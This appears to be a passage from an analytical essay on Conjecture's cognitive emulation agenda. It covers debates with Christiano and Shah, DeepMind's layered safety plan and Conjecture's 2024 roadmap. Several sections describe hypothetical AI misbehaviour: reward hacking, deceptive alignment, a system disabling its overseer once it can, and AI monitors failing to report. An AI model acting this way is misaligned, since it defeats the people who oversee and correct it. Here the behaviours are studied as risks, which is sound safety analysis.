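Even without these practical pressures, a change of agenda would be weak evidence about what Conjecture believed. A research group looks for the field where its own work will add most, which may not be the field most likely to succeed. Suppose a small team thinks interpretability has a 10 per cent chance of making AI safe and cognitive emulation a 1 per cent chance. Several large laboratories already study interpretability, so the team expects its help to raise the 10 per cent only to 10.1. Nobody else is working on cognitive emulation, so its chance would be zero without the team. The team would then do ten times as much good by working on cognitive emulation, even though it considers that approach ten times less likely to work.

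A reader of Conjecture's post asked whether the company considered cognitive emulation the best path for everyone, or only thought that somebody should try it and that Conjecture was well placed to do so. Outsiders would have learned more about the company's view of interpretability from an answer than from the change of agenda. According to the critics, Conjecture had not answered such questions by June.

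Leahy's account of the company in Clearer Thinking suggests that Conjecture could leave an approach without having lost faith in it. He called the company "mission-driven, not thesis-driven" and said that it would not stick to any one method no matter what. He said that it had done a lot of interpretability work at first, but did not say that the work had failed. He described cognitive emulation as the closest thing the company then had to a thesis.

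His argument against interpretability came after the announcement, so it leaves the same uncertainty. He may have held these views all winter and acted on them, or found them more convincing once the company was committed to something else, or partly both. A dated plan or internal discussion from before February 2023 could show which mattered more, but Conjecture has not published one that does.

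The evidence that Conjecture had a limited distrust of trained networks therefore comes mainly from its new design, and much less from its decision to leave interpretability. Conjecture described a system that would contain opaque networks and explained how and why their use should be restricted. This supports the claim that people can trust such networks only as limited, tracked parts of a larger design. Leahy's remarks and the survey make it likely that the company's leaders also expected understanding to come too late and did not trust developers to wait for it. The evidence that they thought understanding would never come is weak, and Leahy's hope for the physicists is direct evidence that they didn't think so.

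## The case for making trained networks trustworthy

In December 2022, while Conjecture was still publishing interpretability results, two of its founders debated researchers who were more hopeful about trained networks. Gabriel Alfour debated Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and Connor Leahy debated Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Neither Christiano nor Shah claimed that anyone understood such networks well or relied on explaining one completely. Shah told Leahy that strong interpretability would help, but he didn't think alignment depended on it. Someone could therefore accept every criticism Leahy later made of interpretability and still prefer to work on trained networks.

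### Finding failures early

Christiano and Alfour talked on Slack on 11 December and published the conversation as *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*. They mainly discussed whether researchers could discover that a safety method didn't work before the failure became catastrophic. Alfour doubted they could. He thought people were bad at breaking abstract ideas such as "intelligence" into testable parts. He also expected AI systems to store information differently once they left the laboratory, so a method might stop working just when people needed it.

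Christiano gave separate answers for two kinds of failure. In reward hacking, a system earns a high score in a way its developers didn't want, for example by disabling whoever gives the scores. In deceptive alignment, it behaves well during training because this serves some other long-term goal. He thought researchers could "almost certainly" study reward hacking in the laboratory in advance and measure whether their remedies worked. He put the chance that they could study deception in advance above 50 per cent, if it turned out to be a problem at all. Neither man estimated how likely deception was.

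Christiano described an experiment that would provide such a look. Researchers put AI systems of increasing ability in a simple environment with a weak overseer, which corrects any cheating it sees. A sufficiently capable system can disable the overseer. If a system behaves well until it can do this, and then disables the overseer with no earlier failed attempts, its good behaviour was no evidence of safety. The researchers could then test remedies on it.

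Christiano thought such a result, together with evidence that a real system might succeed in a takeover, would persuade the leading AI companies to slow down. Alfour expected people to answer that it had only happened in a laboratory. Christiano also saw a technical difficulty. Language models learn from human writing, which in effect gives them a lot of human supervision, so they might behave well under an artificially weak overseer and fail only when their abilities exceeded people's.

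He still thought that researchers could test most plausible safety methods on models that were not yet dangerous. For example, they can try to understand the internals of today's models if a method requires that, or check whether a model can tell a test from real use if a method requires that it can't. This is a strong argument for working with realistic networks, and Conjecture partly concedes it by advising people to learn from existing models before building stronger ones.

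Christiano and Alfour also forecast how much AI companies would spend on alignment. Christiano expected 5 to 50 per cent of their total investment, depending on how serious the risks looked, and Alfour expected 1 to 5 per cent. Christiano expected concern about safety to delay development by three to six months if the risks were significant but subtle, and by one or two years in a typical case that worried him more. Alfour agreed with those estimates. He mainly doubted that the money would pay for useful work, because funders find it hard to recognise good alignment research.

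### A supervisor that learns alongside the planner

Christiano hoped that AI could help people judge plans too complicated for them to assess alone. In the simple version he described to Alfour, one network has two outputs, a planner and a supervisor:

1. The planner proposes an action.
2. A person asks the supervisor what would happen, such as how turning on a machine would affect the temperature of a room.
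3. The person uses the answers to score the plan, and scores the answers themselves by comparing them with other possible answers.
4. Training adjusts the shared network to improve both scores.

Alfour replied with a thought experiment. Suppose the supervisor can judge the effects of plans up to a day ahead, and the planner learns to avoid plans that turn out badly within a day. Later the planner becomes able to plan years ahead. It recommends a plan that will end in disaster much later, and the people and their supervisor approve it.

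Christiano wanted to know how the planner had gained its new ability. He expected that whatever improved the planner would also improve the supervisor, because the two share a network and learn from the same experience. Alfour suggested that the planner might go online, find ten teaching techniques and discover that only the tenth works. Christiano answered that the supervisor would see the same results.

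This meets the objection that the supervisor would know less than the planner, but it doesn't show that the supervisor would use what the network knows when answering questions. Christiano acknowledged this gap and said his research focused on it. His proposal therefore depended on an unsolved problem, though a much narrower one than explaining everything a network does.

### The system around the network

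Alfour then raised a different worry, that as the planner used more tools and kept more notes, it would become one part of a larger system and the network's own beliefs would matter less. Christiano pointed out that the models of the time kept their long-term notes as text, which people could supervise directly. He also suspected Alfour of putting off the explanation, since saying that AI is hard to align because it will build something else that is hard to align doesn't explain why the second thing is hard to align.

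Christiano expected well-aligned AI systems to align their successors. He said that if developers had their systems spend 10 per cent of their time on alignment, training would make them better at it, as it would with any other task. Alfour asked how anyone could be sure that the systems would become good at alignment before they became dangerous. He compared the larger system to human culture, in which writing, markets and states had changed what people pursued. Christiano replied that people who foresaw writing could best have helped by leaving their descendants in a good position to deal with it. He added that AI might bring such changes much faster, but would also speed up the search for solutions.

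By the end, Alfour and Christiano agreed on where their views differed. Alfour feared that even well-aligned networks would become components of a larger, unaligned system, and Christiano accepted that interpretability and his other technical tools would do little about this. He also granted that a network with something like pencil and paper could in principle disempower everyone "without having any kind of internal representation of that fact". But he thought such problems would become severe only when AI systems were much better than people at reasoning about them, so the more urgent task for people was to align the networks that would have to deal with these problems.

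Alfour's worry resembles the technical argument in Leahy's MIT talk, and Alfour stated it eleven weeks before Conjecture announced cognitive emulation. This makes it more likely that doubts about interpretability contributed to the company's change of agenda, although Alfour didn't mention any such change to Christiano.

### How much warning to expect

In *Shah (DeepMind) and Leahy (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* (Jimenez, 2023), a transcript published on 1 May 2023, Leahy and Shah tried to find out why Leahy was so much more pessimistic. When the moderator asked how likely advanced AI was to get out of control and disempower humanity, Leahy said 90 per cent and Shah said less likely than not. Yet they agreed about a lot. Both expected AI systems to apply their abilities to new situations, thought the systems' goals might not carry over in the same way, and expected AI that could improve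 itself to improve faster and faster.

Leahy expected something like a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities rise suddenly and its behaviour departs from what people intended. He disliked the term because it suggested deception, which he didn't consider necessary for disaster. His main example was humanity, which went from farming to space travel in a very short time and stopped serving evolution's "goal" of leaving as many descendants as possible. An editor's note to the transcript gives contraception as an example.

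Christiano had answered the analogy with evolution in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He thought people could, if they tried, breed animals somewhat smarter than humans that were still friendly and docile. Evolution selected only for reproductive success, whereas a breeder can check each generation's temperament. The comparison helps the optimists only if developers can tell a docile AI system from one that is pretending to be docile.

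Shah thought people might be able to keep up with AI for long enough. By this he meant that they could judge with high confidence, perhaps after a lot of effort, whether any single decision was good or bad. If they could do this until AI systems pursued goals as consistently as people do, he thought they had a reasonable chance of giving those systems roughly the right motives. He expected at least a year between systems of that kind and any system able to take over the world. Leahy thought the gap might be shorter. He thought a system with GPT-4's computing power and training data and a person's consistency might already be AGI, and by then it would be too late.

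Shah described one plausible way the year might go well, though he didn't present it as what he most expected. Developers would already have better tools and trained teams of supervisors, who would watch the system more closely as they saw it becoming more consistent. They would notice and penalise every act that people didn't want, and interpretability tools would reveal further cases, including attempts to deceive. The system might still have learned to hide a different goal, but the outcome would be good if the right motives were simpler for training to produce.

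Leahy objected that it amounted to saying alignment gets solved in worlds where people develop the tools to solve it. When he asked for a strong reason to expect those tools, Shah answered that "people are trying to do it". Leahy replied that at most about 200 people were, and that they were still struggling with easier versions of the problem. Shah's reason was weak, but he had less to prove than Leahy did, because a plausible path to safety is enough to make 90 per cent look overconfident. Leahy had argued earlier that nobody could rule out a sudden jump, which is a good reason to worry about one but doesn't make it likely.

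### Lilac and violet

They disagreed most sharply about what counts as progress. Leahy imagined a language model that sometimes calls violet things lilac. Shah suggested training it further on correct examples. Leahy wanted a technique that would ensure the right word even in cases nobody had checked. He said a model trained to write summaries might have a bizarre fault that appeared only with seventeenth-century Bulgarian literature, and that its developers would find out when a customer tried it.

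Shah rejected this as a test of present methods. He thought researchers should be able to correct a model that behaves badly even though it knows enough to behave well. If a model can't tell lilac from violet, it lacks an ability, so its mistakes are weak evidence about its motives. He also thought changing what a model appears to be trying to do was much easier than giving it a new ability, since a little more training will make a language model write summaries.

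If developers find a hundred faults in a model and repair 99, then by Shah's standard their methods are good and they should keep improving them. Leahy would ask about the faults they didn't find. Shah's standard is the better measure of whether a field is advancing, but Leahy's is the right one for deciding whether to release a system that could do irreparable damage with a single undiscovered fault.

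### The argument and Conjecture's answers

The case that Christiano and Shah made can be set out in four premises:

1. Powerful AI will probably consist of trained networks.
2. Safety methods must therefore work on trained networks, and must be ready in time.
3. Progress will be gradual enough for developers to learn from one generation of models about the next.
4. Partial understanding, combined with testing and oversight, can then reduce the risk without a proof of safety.

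Shah later led the writing of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a long statement of Google DeepMind's approach that defends all four. Shah and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to present methods exceeding human ability, and thought it plausible that powerful systems would arrive by 2030.

Conjecture accepted that most developers were building such networks but thought governments should stop them. In October 2023 it proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Under the proposal, MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. This answer is fair, because predicting that companies will build something is no reason to let them. But the first premise still holds if the moratorium fails.

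The two sides drew opposite conclusions from short timelines. Shah and colleagues preferred methods that developers could quickly add to how they already built models, since some approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees might not be ready in time. Conjecture saw little use in methods that were ready in time but didn't work. On its website, Conjecture claims a consensus among AI safety researchers that no known technique makes superintelligent systems safe. Shah and colleagues could agree with that, because they planned only for abilities that might appear over the next several increases in scale and left the new risks of superintelligence to later research. Their plan is at risk only if AI advances beyond those abilities before the later research is done.

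That makes the third premise crucial. Shah and colleagues assumed that abilities would not jump far without a large increase in computing power or research effort, but they set no limit on how fast those could grow. If AI systems automated much of AI research, each model might be only slightly better than the last and still arrive weeks after it. Developers would have useful evidence but hardly any time to act on it. Shah and colleagues proposed giving AI more of the safety work. Neel Nanda, who contributed to the paper, suggested something similar in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that if developers can be fairly sure one system isn't sabotaging them, that system may help them be surer of the next, then added, "Or maybe not." Alfour had feared that dangerous changes would come too late for anyone to study them properly, and this kind of acceleration would make that more plausible.

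For the fourth premise, Shah and colleagues relied on several layers of protection. Developers first try to train the model to have the right aims. They then limit its access and monitor it constantly, as they would an employee who might be disloyal. A monitor that takes little compute reads everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable one. Leahy's answer to Shah applies here too, since each layer may have gaps that nobody has thought to test.

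Some of the recommended protections closely resemble cognitive emulation. Shah and colleagues suggested giving AI well-defined tasks and clearly limited resources, and designing models to write out their reasoning for people to inspect. But they warned that the written reasoning might not match what the network had computed. To avoid this problem, Conjecture wanted a trace whose steps cause the result. Shah and colleagues left inherently interpretable networks out of their plan because such networks seemed hard to scale up and would probably perform much worse. The same doubt about performance applies to cognitive emulation.

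### Whether anyone can offer a guarantee

The demand for certainty came up again in the discussion of *Reasons for my pessimism about mechanistic interpretability*. The post's author argued that interpretability had so far produced statements about particular cases, while safety might need statements about all cases. Researchers can show that a "horse" feature is active while a model reads a sentence about horses, but they don't know how to tell whether the model treats any given sentence as being about horses. Similarly, someone who found a "deception" feature would not know whether the model could deceive people without it.

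A contributor to the interpretability section of the Google DeepMind paper broadly agreed that guarantees from interpretability "seem pretty doomed". But they thought that no method could provide guarantees, because neural networks are far too complex, and that people needed plans that didn't depend on guarantees. If so, interpretability's lack of guarantees is no reason to prefer another way of studying or training large networks.

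The paper's account of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, fits this reply.

| Type of argument | What developers would claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause severe harm even if it tried | It may soon stop being true |
| Supervision | People would notice harmful outputs and prevent the harm | AI monitors may be misaligned too, and fail to report |
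| Incentives | Training rewarded the intended goal, so the model pursues it | Developers can't easily show that training covered the situations the model will meet |
| Understanding | Analysis of the finished model shows that all its outputs are safe | Researchers were still far from this in 2025 |

Only the last type would come close to a guarantee, so Shah and colleagues mostly agreed with Conjecture about the state of the science. They disagreed about whether developers could responsibly continue with the other three.

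The reply about guarantees is weaker against cognitive emulation than against rival methods of interpretability, because it relies on the complexity of neural networks and Conjecture proposed to use them for less of the work. Engineers can prove things about ordinary programs, and they can strictly limit what a network can output, as in the contract pipeline. But a CoEm would still get most of its intuition from language models. Some of its actions could therefore have guaranteed limits, but there would be no guarantee of good judgement.

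Another commenter compared interpretability with medicine. Only a twenty-year study can show for certain that a drug won't kill people twenty years later, yet regulators approve drugs sooner, often without knowing how they work, and this has mostly gone well. The comparison supports acting on incomplete evidence. It is weaker for deceptive networks, because a drug doesn't behave differently in a trial, and regulators can usually withdraw a harmful drug before it kills most of the patients taking it.

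### What a passed test is worth

The same commenter suggested building deliberately misaligned models and checking whether interpretability tools could detect the fault. Such trials would show what share of bad models a tool catches. If p is the chance that a model is deceptive before the test, c is the share of deceptive models that the test catches, and honest models always pass, then

chance of deception after a pass = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

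Tests can greatly reduce the risk of trusting a deceptive model, even without a complete explanation of any model. If 200 of 1,000 models are deceptive, and a test catches 80 per cent of those and passes all 800 honest models, then 40 of the 840 models that pass are deceptive. A pass therefore lowers the chance of deception from 20 per cent to about 4.8 per cent. A second test that catches 80 per cent of the remaining 40 leaves 8 deceptive models among 808, or about 1 per cent.

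The calculation assumes that a second test would catch some of the models that fooled the first, and that tests catch models that became deceptive by themselves as often as those that researchers made deceptive on purpose. Conjecture's founders had reason to doubt both assumptions. If the 40 models that fooled the first test also fool the second, the figure stays at 4.8 per cent however many similar tests follow. If the test catches 80 per cent of the models made deceptive on purpose but only 10 per cent of those that became deceptive by themselves, 180 of the 980 models that pass are deceptive, which is still 18 per cent. Christiano hoped that laboratory results would carry over and Alfour doubted that they would, so in effect they made different guesses about c.

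If both sides accepted evidence of this kind, interpretability could be worth doing without explaining whole networks, but each tool would have to catch faults that easier tests miss. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", simple detectors that researchers train on a network's activations, because they work. Shah and colleagues wrote that methods based only on correlation, as probes are, give little confidence in their conclusions. They wrote that studies of the weights themselves can give a lot of confidence but had succeeded only on toy language models. Low confidence is enough for finding faults, since a team can check each suspected fault by experiment, but a decision to release a powerful system requires much more confidence.

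Conjecture could no longer reject trained networks just because they lacked guarantees. It would have to argue that a CoEm left less risk than a monitored network, perhaps because a system with fewer abilities could do less harm when a test missed something. Cognitive emulation would also have to pass the same kinds of tests, including tests of its opaque parts.

Neither side would be committed to releasing a system. A 1 per cent chance of deception may be acceptable in a program that summarises documents, but hardly in one that could disempower everyone. If the best available tests couldn't bring the risk low enough, partial evidence would be a reason not to release the system, and a strong argument for the moratorium Conjecture wanted.

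## Whether cognitive emulation could be built, and what was built

In 2023 nobody could test a cognitive emulation against a monitored network, because people had only Conjecture's description of the properties an emulation should have. The reader who called the announcement a wish added that little of the alignment problem would be left if anyone could carry out an instruction to build humanlike systems without Magic.

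Nobody has a procedure for building a program that chooses chess moves for the same reasons people do, or an agreed way to check that a finished program does this. By comparison, an engineer designing a bridge for 40-tonne lorries can calculate the loads and choose the steel.

On 9 March 2023, three readers published *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, asking which past work had shown how to build powerful systems that people understand, and what a single experiment in the new agenda would look like. They thought the value of the proposal lay in minimising Magic, which Conjecture had hardly explained. They also asked how many technical researchers would work on it, and whether it could succeed without governments banning everyone else from training systems that relied on Magic. They accepted that some answers might have to stay secret.

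Leahy thanked them and said Conjecture planned to answer in a follow-up post within a couple of weeks. Someone later asked in the same discussion whether the answers were still coming, and got no reply there. Conjecture's July introduction and Leahy's podcast interviews briefly addressed a few of the questions, but the company didn't set out its research plan in any detail until the end of 2024.

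Another reader wondered why a company with methods for controlling powerful AI would hide them from the developers who most needed them. Conjecture probably feared that a rival would use a good way of building reliable components to build a more capable system without the limits.

### Skill that nobody can write down

The club player who described their own chess as mostly opaque intuition said that AlphaZero seemed to play the same way, and that human intelligence in general looked like a lot of opaque networks with a simple search on top. If so, AlphaZero already comes close to being good at chess for the reasons people are, and a faithful copy of human thinking would be full of Magic. That would be awkward for Conjecture, because developers would often have to choose between a system that thinks like a person and one that people can understand.

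Another reader thought the proposal resembled attempts before deep learning to build AI by writing out rules for reasoning. Those systems did poorly, and the field advanced once researchers accepted Magic. Conjecture's design has the advantage that it can use a language model where the rules don't cover a case, but it is unclear how often that would happen.

Leahy came back to this in the discussion of the company's 2024 roadmap. He wrote that networks easily recognise dogs in photographs, that doing it in ordinary code is "hell", and that no theory predicts which tasks will be like that. He didn't expect such a theory sooner than a solution to P versus NP, an open problem about whether every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find. He thought that until then engineers should use as much code as they can and put limits on the networks that do the rest.

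That is sensible engineering advice, but it implies that nobody can say beforehand how much Magic a job will need. Builders could find out afterwards by experiment. In a chess program where a network suggests moves and explicit code checks them, they could replace the network with a random choice among legal moves. If the program then lost to beginners, most of its skill had come from the network, which nobody understood.

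A contract checker would probably do better in such an experiment, because the company's rules are explicit and the network only has to find the clauses they apply to. Cognitive emulation therefore looks most feasible for work that people already do by written procedure. Conjecture's larger plan depended on using these systems to speed up alignment research, which is much harder to emulate because researchers rely heavily on hunches.

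### What understood steps can add up to

Dividing a task into steps introduces a problem of its own. If ten steps each succeed 99 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

so about one job in ten goes wrong. With a hundred steps, only 37 per cent of jobs come out right. A network that does the whole job at once may well do better.

The remedy is to check the work between steps, which an end-to-end system makes difficult. Suppose a check after each step catches 90 per cent of the errors and never rejects correct work, and the system then repeats the failed step once. The chance of success per step rises to

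0.99 + (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.9989

and ten steps now all succeed about 98.9 per cent of the time, a hundred steps about 90 per cent. So the design can be reliable, provided that good checks exist for most of the steps. Arithmetic and quotations are easy to check. For a judgement such as whether a supplier seems honest, the check may be another opaque network with the same blind spots as the first.

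Reliability also doesn't guarantee safety, because a pipeline can carry out every step correctly and still do something nobody foresaw. One example is the arithmetic rule that halves a whole number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 26, this reaches 1 in ten steps. Starting from 27, it climbs above 9,000 and takes 111 steps. A child can follow the rule, yet mathematicians worked for decades without settling whether every starting number leads to 1.

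One commenter on Conjecture's proposal argued that having many components does not by itself make a system interpretable or easy to correct, and that builders have to demonstrate these properties for each design. The commenter added that a language model does not become interpretable by writing out a plan in English.

Still, a programmer who can't predict the arithmetic sequence can easily limit it by stopping after 50 steps or at the first number above 1,000. The better argument for bounded systems is that a developer may likewise be able to limit the money a system can spend or the people it can contact without predicting what it will do within those limits. The system could still do harm without exceeding them, for example by giving persuasive bad advice to the one person it is allowed to talk to.

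*Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* raised a related difficulty about learning. Scientists who completely understood a two-year-old's brain might know what the child can do now, but not what the same brain will be able to do at thirty. One of the three readers thought that forecasting how a system's error rate falls with experience would be about as hard for an understandable AI as for any other. Conjecture could avoid the problem by freezing the components, so that the system acquired a new skill only when somebody added it. But a frozen system lacks much of what makes people useful, and once it may add skills for itself, its future abilities are again hard to forecast.

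In the roadmap discussion, Leahy said he hoped to make problems of this kind irrelevant, though he didn't claim to have solved them. If developers couldn't ensure that a system would behave properly, they could build something simpler instead and learn from that. He thought this would also help them tell whether a system had failed because it lacked ability or because it was pursuing the wrong thing. He expected people to talk less about agents and goals as understanding improved, much as someone who could build an organism from its cells would no longer need psychology to predict its behavior.

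His questioner answered that a rough theory can be wrong in two ways. Newton's physics left out detail but still works for most purposes, whereas the medieval theory of four bodily humours was confused from the start and had to be abandoned. The questioner thought the idea of an agent steering towards outcomes was like Newton's physics, and that a better theory would refine it rather than discard it. If so, Conjecture risked making steady progress on easy systems while leaving for last the problems that appear when software is capable enough to modify itself. Leahy's policy of not building what you can't control is safe as long as everyone keeps to it, but that doesn't show it leads to systems powerful enough for Conjecture's plan.

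### Many copies, running fast

Conjecture relied on societies' experience of living with human beings. Wei Dai, commenting on the February post, doubted that this experience was so encouraging. He wrote that people evidently didn't know how to build a company whose leaders would refrain from racing to develop AI, and that even organisations founded to make AI safe had joined the race. Someone replied that, unlike in Victorian times, food companies no longer knowingly sell poison and medicine does more good than harm. That is fair, but the improvements took generations, and the people regulators had to control could not copy themselves.

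A later commenter thought the proposal faced a dilemma. One human-level system running at human speed would offer a company nothing it couldn't get by hiring someone, while a thousand of them running a thousand times faster would do a million years of work every year. The commenter expected such a collection to behave as a different kind of system, under internal pressures nobody had designed, and said Conjecture had no plan for aligning it.

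Many cases fall between those extremes. Twenty copies at five times human speed would do the work of a hundred people, the size of many ordinary companies. If a reviewer needs an hour to check what one person produces in a day, checking that work would take a hundred hours a day, or about 13 reviewers. The thousand fast copies would need 125,000. The need for human supervision therefore roughly limits the scheme to a scale well above one extra employee and far below the commenter's extreme case.

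Nothing in the design would stop a user from exceeding that ceiling. Leahy told the Future of Life Institute in April 2023 that he expected a CoEm would be easy to make superhuman "by just like, changing variables", and that it would then no longer be safe.

One reader thought the idea would make a good law because a legislator could state it simply: an AI may do nothing you couldn't pay an employee to do. Such a law would restrict the kind of work but not the amount. A commenter on the March questions asked whether a system that writes long texts in seconds, day and night, is still within the human range, and Conjecture's post gives no clear answer.

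The range of human ability is also not fixed. Another reader observed that people were poor at arithmetic until they had a good notation for numbers. Someone who can work out 47 × 23 in columns would struggle to do it with Roman numerals. A system confined to human methods could invent a notation that improved some other skill as much, perhaps persuasion. If the system kept an accurate trace, its supervisors would have a record of the invention, though they might not understand what it was for.

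### Competing with end-to-end training

Conjecture had conceded that cognitive emulation was a slower route to AGI. One sceptical reader thought it was harder than building AGI by any other means, so some other system would be the first to help much with alignment research. The reader also expected the step from a helpful system to a dangerous one to be short, so the danger would arrive before a CoEm became useful.

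A more hopeful reader cited the sequencing of the human genome. The public project took about ten years, and a rival that started nearly seven years later with a different technology finished at around the same time. This shows that a group with a faster method can start late and still catch up, but Conjecture was starting late with a slower method.

Conjecture's resources were also small. A reader with a background in neuroscience guessed that finishing in two or three years would take hundreds or thousands of people and hundreds of millions of dollars, if not billions, while Conjecture seemed to have a handful of people and a few million dollars. The reader was not confident in this guess, and it may be much too high because it assumed a good deal of work on the brain's circuits, which Conjecture had ruled out.

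In its July 2023 introduction, Conjecture agreed that these systems would be less powerful than superintelligence, and wrote that "this is the point". On this view, a CoEm needs to be useful but doesn't need to be the most powerful system. That answers the objection only if developers trying to build the most powerful system have to stop.

Alexandre Variengien, an intern at Conjecture in the summer of 2023, gave the clearest account of the company's strategy. He wrote it to see whether he could present the strategy as Conjecture's leaders would, including points he didn't necessarily agree with. Employees commented on a draft, and he published a version about six months after writing the first. When a reader objected that a few developers would always keep building opaque systems and would overpower everyone else, he replied that cognitive emulation was never meant to compete with them. Most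 safety research tries to keep the "alignment tax" low, meaning the extra cost or lost performance a developer accepts for safety, so that companies will adopt the results. Conjecture's agenda instead assumed a world in which international rules already governed AI development and were enforced well enough to prevent an unsafe rival anywhere.

Variengien therefore concluded that the technical agenda belonged with the proposal for a single international AGI institution and with a public effort to persuade people that building ever larger opaque networks was one corporate story about the future, not the natural course of events. He was not speaking for Conjecture, but its staff had read his account and liked it, so it is better evidence than an outsider's guess.

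The objection about speed is close to decisive without such rules but much weaker with them, since even a system that took ten years longer could still be worth having. In April 2023, Leahy had described a different order of events. He told the Future of Life Institute that if he had a CoEm, he would use it to produce enormous economic value and would offer people whatever they wanted in return for not building AGI. He also expected to work closely with governments to keep it secure. In that version, the CoEm comes first and helps bring about the agreement, so it would have to be valuable enough to tempt people who had powerful systems of their own. One reader of the interview asked whether this was a safer design or "just another horse entering the race".

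By the time of the roadmap, Leahy's position was closer to Variengien's. A commenter pointed out that developers often give up legibility to gain ability, and would be tempted to do so inside Conjecture's framework as well. Leahy replied that anyone who did so had left the framework, and added, "Ultimately, this is a governance problem, not a technical problem." The commenter thought this was a bad thing to leave to governance, because Conjecture was betting that regulators would recognise a fuzzy boundary between legible and illegible systems, that the legible ones would be nearly as good, and that governments would care enough about tracing blame for failures to accept a delay.

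### The roadmap for cognitive software

Leahy and Alfour published the company's roadmap on 2 December 2024. *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, the version they posted for forum readers, lists all five phases, ending with cognitive emulation. They use "cognitive software" for programs that do what you could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern. They argue that in most engineering, people have to understand a system better before they can make it do much more, but AI developers can make a system more capable by adding data and computing power. The roadmap was meant to make understanding and capability advance together again.

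In Phase 1, Conjecture built ordinary infrastructure. Its researchers had found that databases, logins and servers slowed them down more than a lack of ideas did, so the company built an online platform called Tactics. A user could write a small program, called a tactic, and immediately have a working service that other programs could call. The shortest example was a single line of code that prompts a language model to name a random fluffy mammal and stores the answer. Users could switch between model providers.

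Phase 2 was a programming language, CTAC, short for Cognitive Tactics. Leahy and Alfour thought that programming languages were already the best-developed way of telling a computer what a person wants. They were inspired by Ltac, a language for guiding a program that checks mathematical proofs. Ltac's "try" command attempts a step and restores the previous state of the proof if the step fails. In most languages, a programmer would have to save and restore the state by hand. Conjecture wanted similar commands for work with language models, such as one that checks the recent trace and pauses the program until a person has examined it. It also considered tracking uncertainty throughout a program. The company called CTAC an "early proof of concept".

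Phase 3, horizontal scaling, meant adding many tasks of about the same difficulty without losing control of the whole system. It was modeled on Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 learns to play the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 plays by writing short programs for skills such as making a chest, and later programs can reuse earlier ones. The system therefore stores what it learns in code that people can read, while GPT-4's network stays the same.

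This is the most concrete answer Conjecture gave to readers who had asked for an example. But Voyager's library, which began with sensible skills, later filled up with near-duplicates such as "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A supervisor could read any one of these, but nobody would know what a library of thousands could do as a whole. Leahy and Alfour wanted people to be able to step in before a program runs, while it runs, and afterwards by studying its trace. They had built some debugging tools for this, but the tools were not ready for release.

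They also explained why a government might care about readable systems. If somebody at Facebook had written a line of code that made an ethnic minority's posts less visible, a court could find the line, its author and the managers who approved it. When a trained network has the same effect, everyone can blame the algorithm. The example gives even people who don't expect AI to cause a catastrophe a reason to want readable systems.

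Phase 4, vertical scaling, was for harder tasks that require the network itself to learn something. Conjecture wanted to teach a model one piece of knowledge at a time, check how it had generalised from it, and undo the training if the result was wrong. For example, developers who teach a model to answer questions using comments that programmers have left in their code may unintentionally also teach it something about how programmers think. If the model has already been trained on much of the internet, they can't be sure what it had learned beforehand, so Leahy and Alfour imagined an "Empty Language Model" that would first learn patterns of language and reasoning without any facts.

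It is doubtful how far anyone could separate a model's language ability from its factual knowledge. A model that learns to continue "The capital of France is" with the name of a city learns about both grammar and France from the same sentence. Removing facts afterwards is also hard. One reader of the roadmap tried to make Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, forget who Michael Jordan was, and came close but did not fully succeed.

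Conjecture said an Empty Language Model was too expensive for it to build. A commenter asked why, since the obstacle seemed to be a lack of theory. Leahy answered that he couldn't afford the computers or another research team, and that he needed experiments before theory would help. Someone else thought a doctoral student with two GPUs might make progress. The company instead worked on training existing models further. It reported significant progress and said it thought it knew "how to get all the way", but gave no results that outsiders could check.

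Phase 5 was cognitive emulation itself. One milestone would be to collect the techniques that mathematicians pass on mostly by word of mouth and write them down precisely enough for programs to reuse. This would turn some human Magic into explicit method, which the chess player had thought impossible. Leahy and Alfour said they had already done a fair amount of work on Phases 4 and 5. They wrote that they had a lot to say about what human cognition is and how to achieve it, but left that for another day.

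Leahy told commenters that he was most confident in the first three phases, which are the closest to existing software engineering. A company could complete all three without showing that cognitive emulation works. The roadmap also assumed that people would choose not to go straight for superintelligence. One reader, who had valued Conjecture's focus on extinction risk, complained that the essay had "lost the plot" because so much of it was about low-quality AI content and its effect on the internet.

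### What the public could use

Tactics and CTAC were the parts of this plan that people could try at the end of 2024. Measured against the proposal of February 2023, they look like this:

| What a CoEm should do | What Tactics and CTAC offered |
|---|---|
| Follow the logic of human thinking | Users could write such steps, but the tools did not require it |
| Use little Magic, and keep track of it | The code showed each call to a language model, but a single call could do the whole job |
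| Have predictable, limited abilities | The roadmap gives no general limit and no test of one |
| Stay within the human range | Users could connect models from several providers, with no stated cap on ability |
| Accept new tasks and correction | Users could read and edit their own programs |

The second row is the most encouraging for Conjecture. A visible call to a model works rather like the "unsafe" label in Rust. Yet the one-line program about mammals is as opaque as a chatbot, and a developer could as easily use the same line to request a business plan. Tactics made it convenient for careful developers to build bounded systems, but it didn't prevent careless developers from building unbounded ones.

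Leahy and Alfour reported no comparison between a program written with these tools and a single model doing the same work, so the roadmap does not show whether the approach could compete even on simple tasks. Conjecture could have tested this without much difficulty by giving a few hundred contracts to a pipeline and to one large model, counting the errors, and recording how long a person took to find and repair each one. The time taken matters most, because easier repair was the advantage Conjecture claimed.

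The company's next articles were tutorials on building a copy of Infinite Craft, a game about combining things to make new things (5 December 2024), and a simple text-based game (13 December). Conjecture's home page still listed these as its latest articles in April 2025. Neither these releases nor Verbalize, the company's earlier speech-to-text program, met the 2023 criteria, and Conjecture did not claim in its roadmap to have a finished system that did. If its private work came closer, the company has not shown this publicly.

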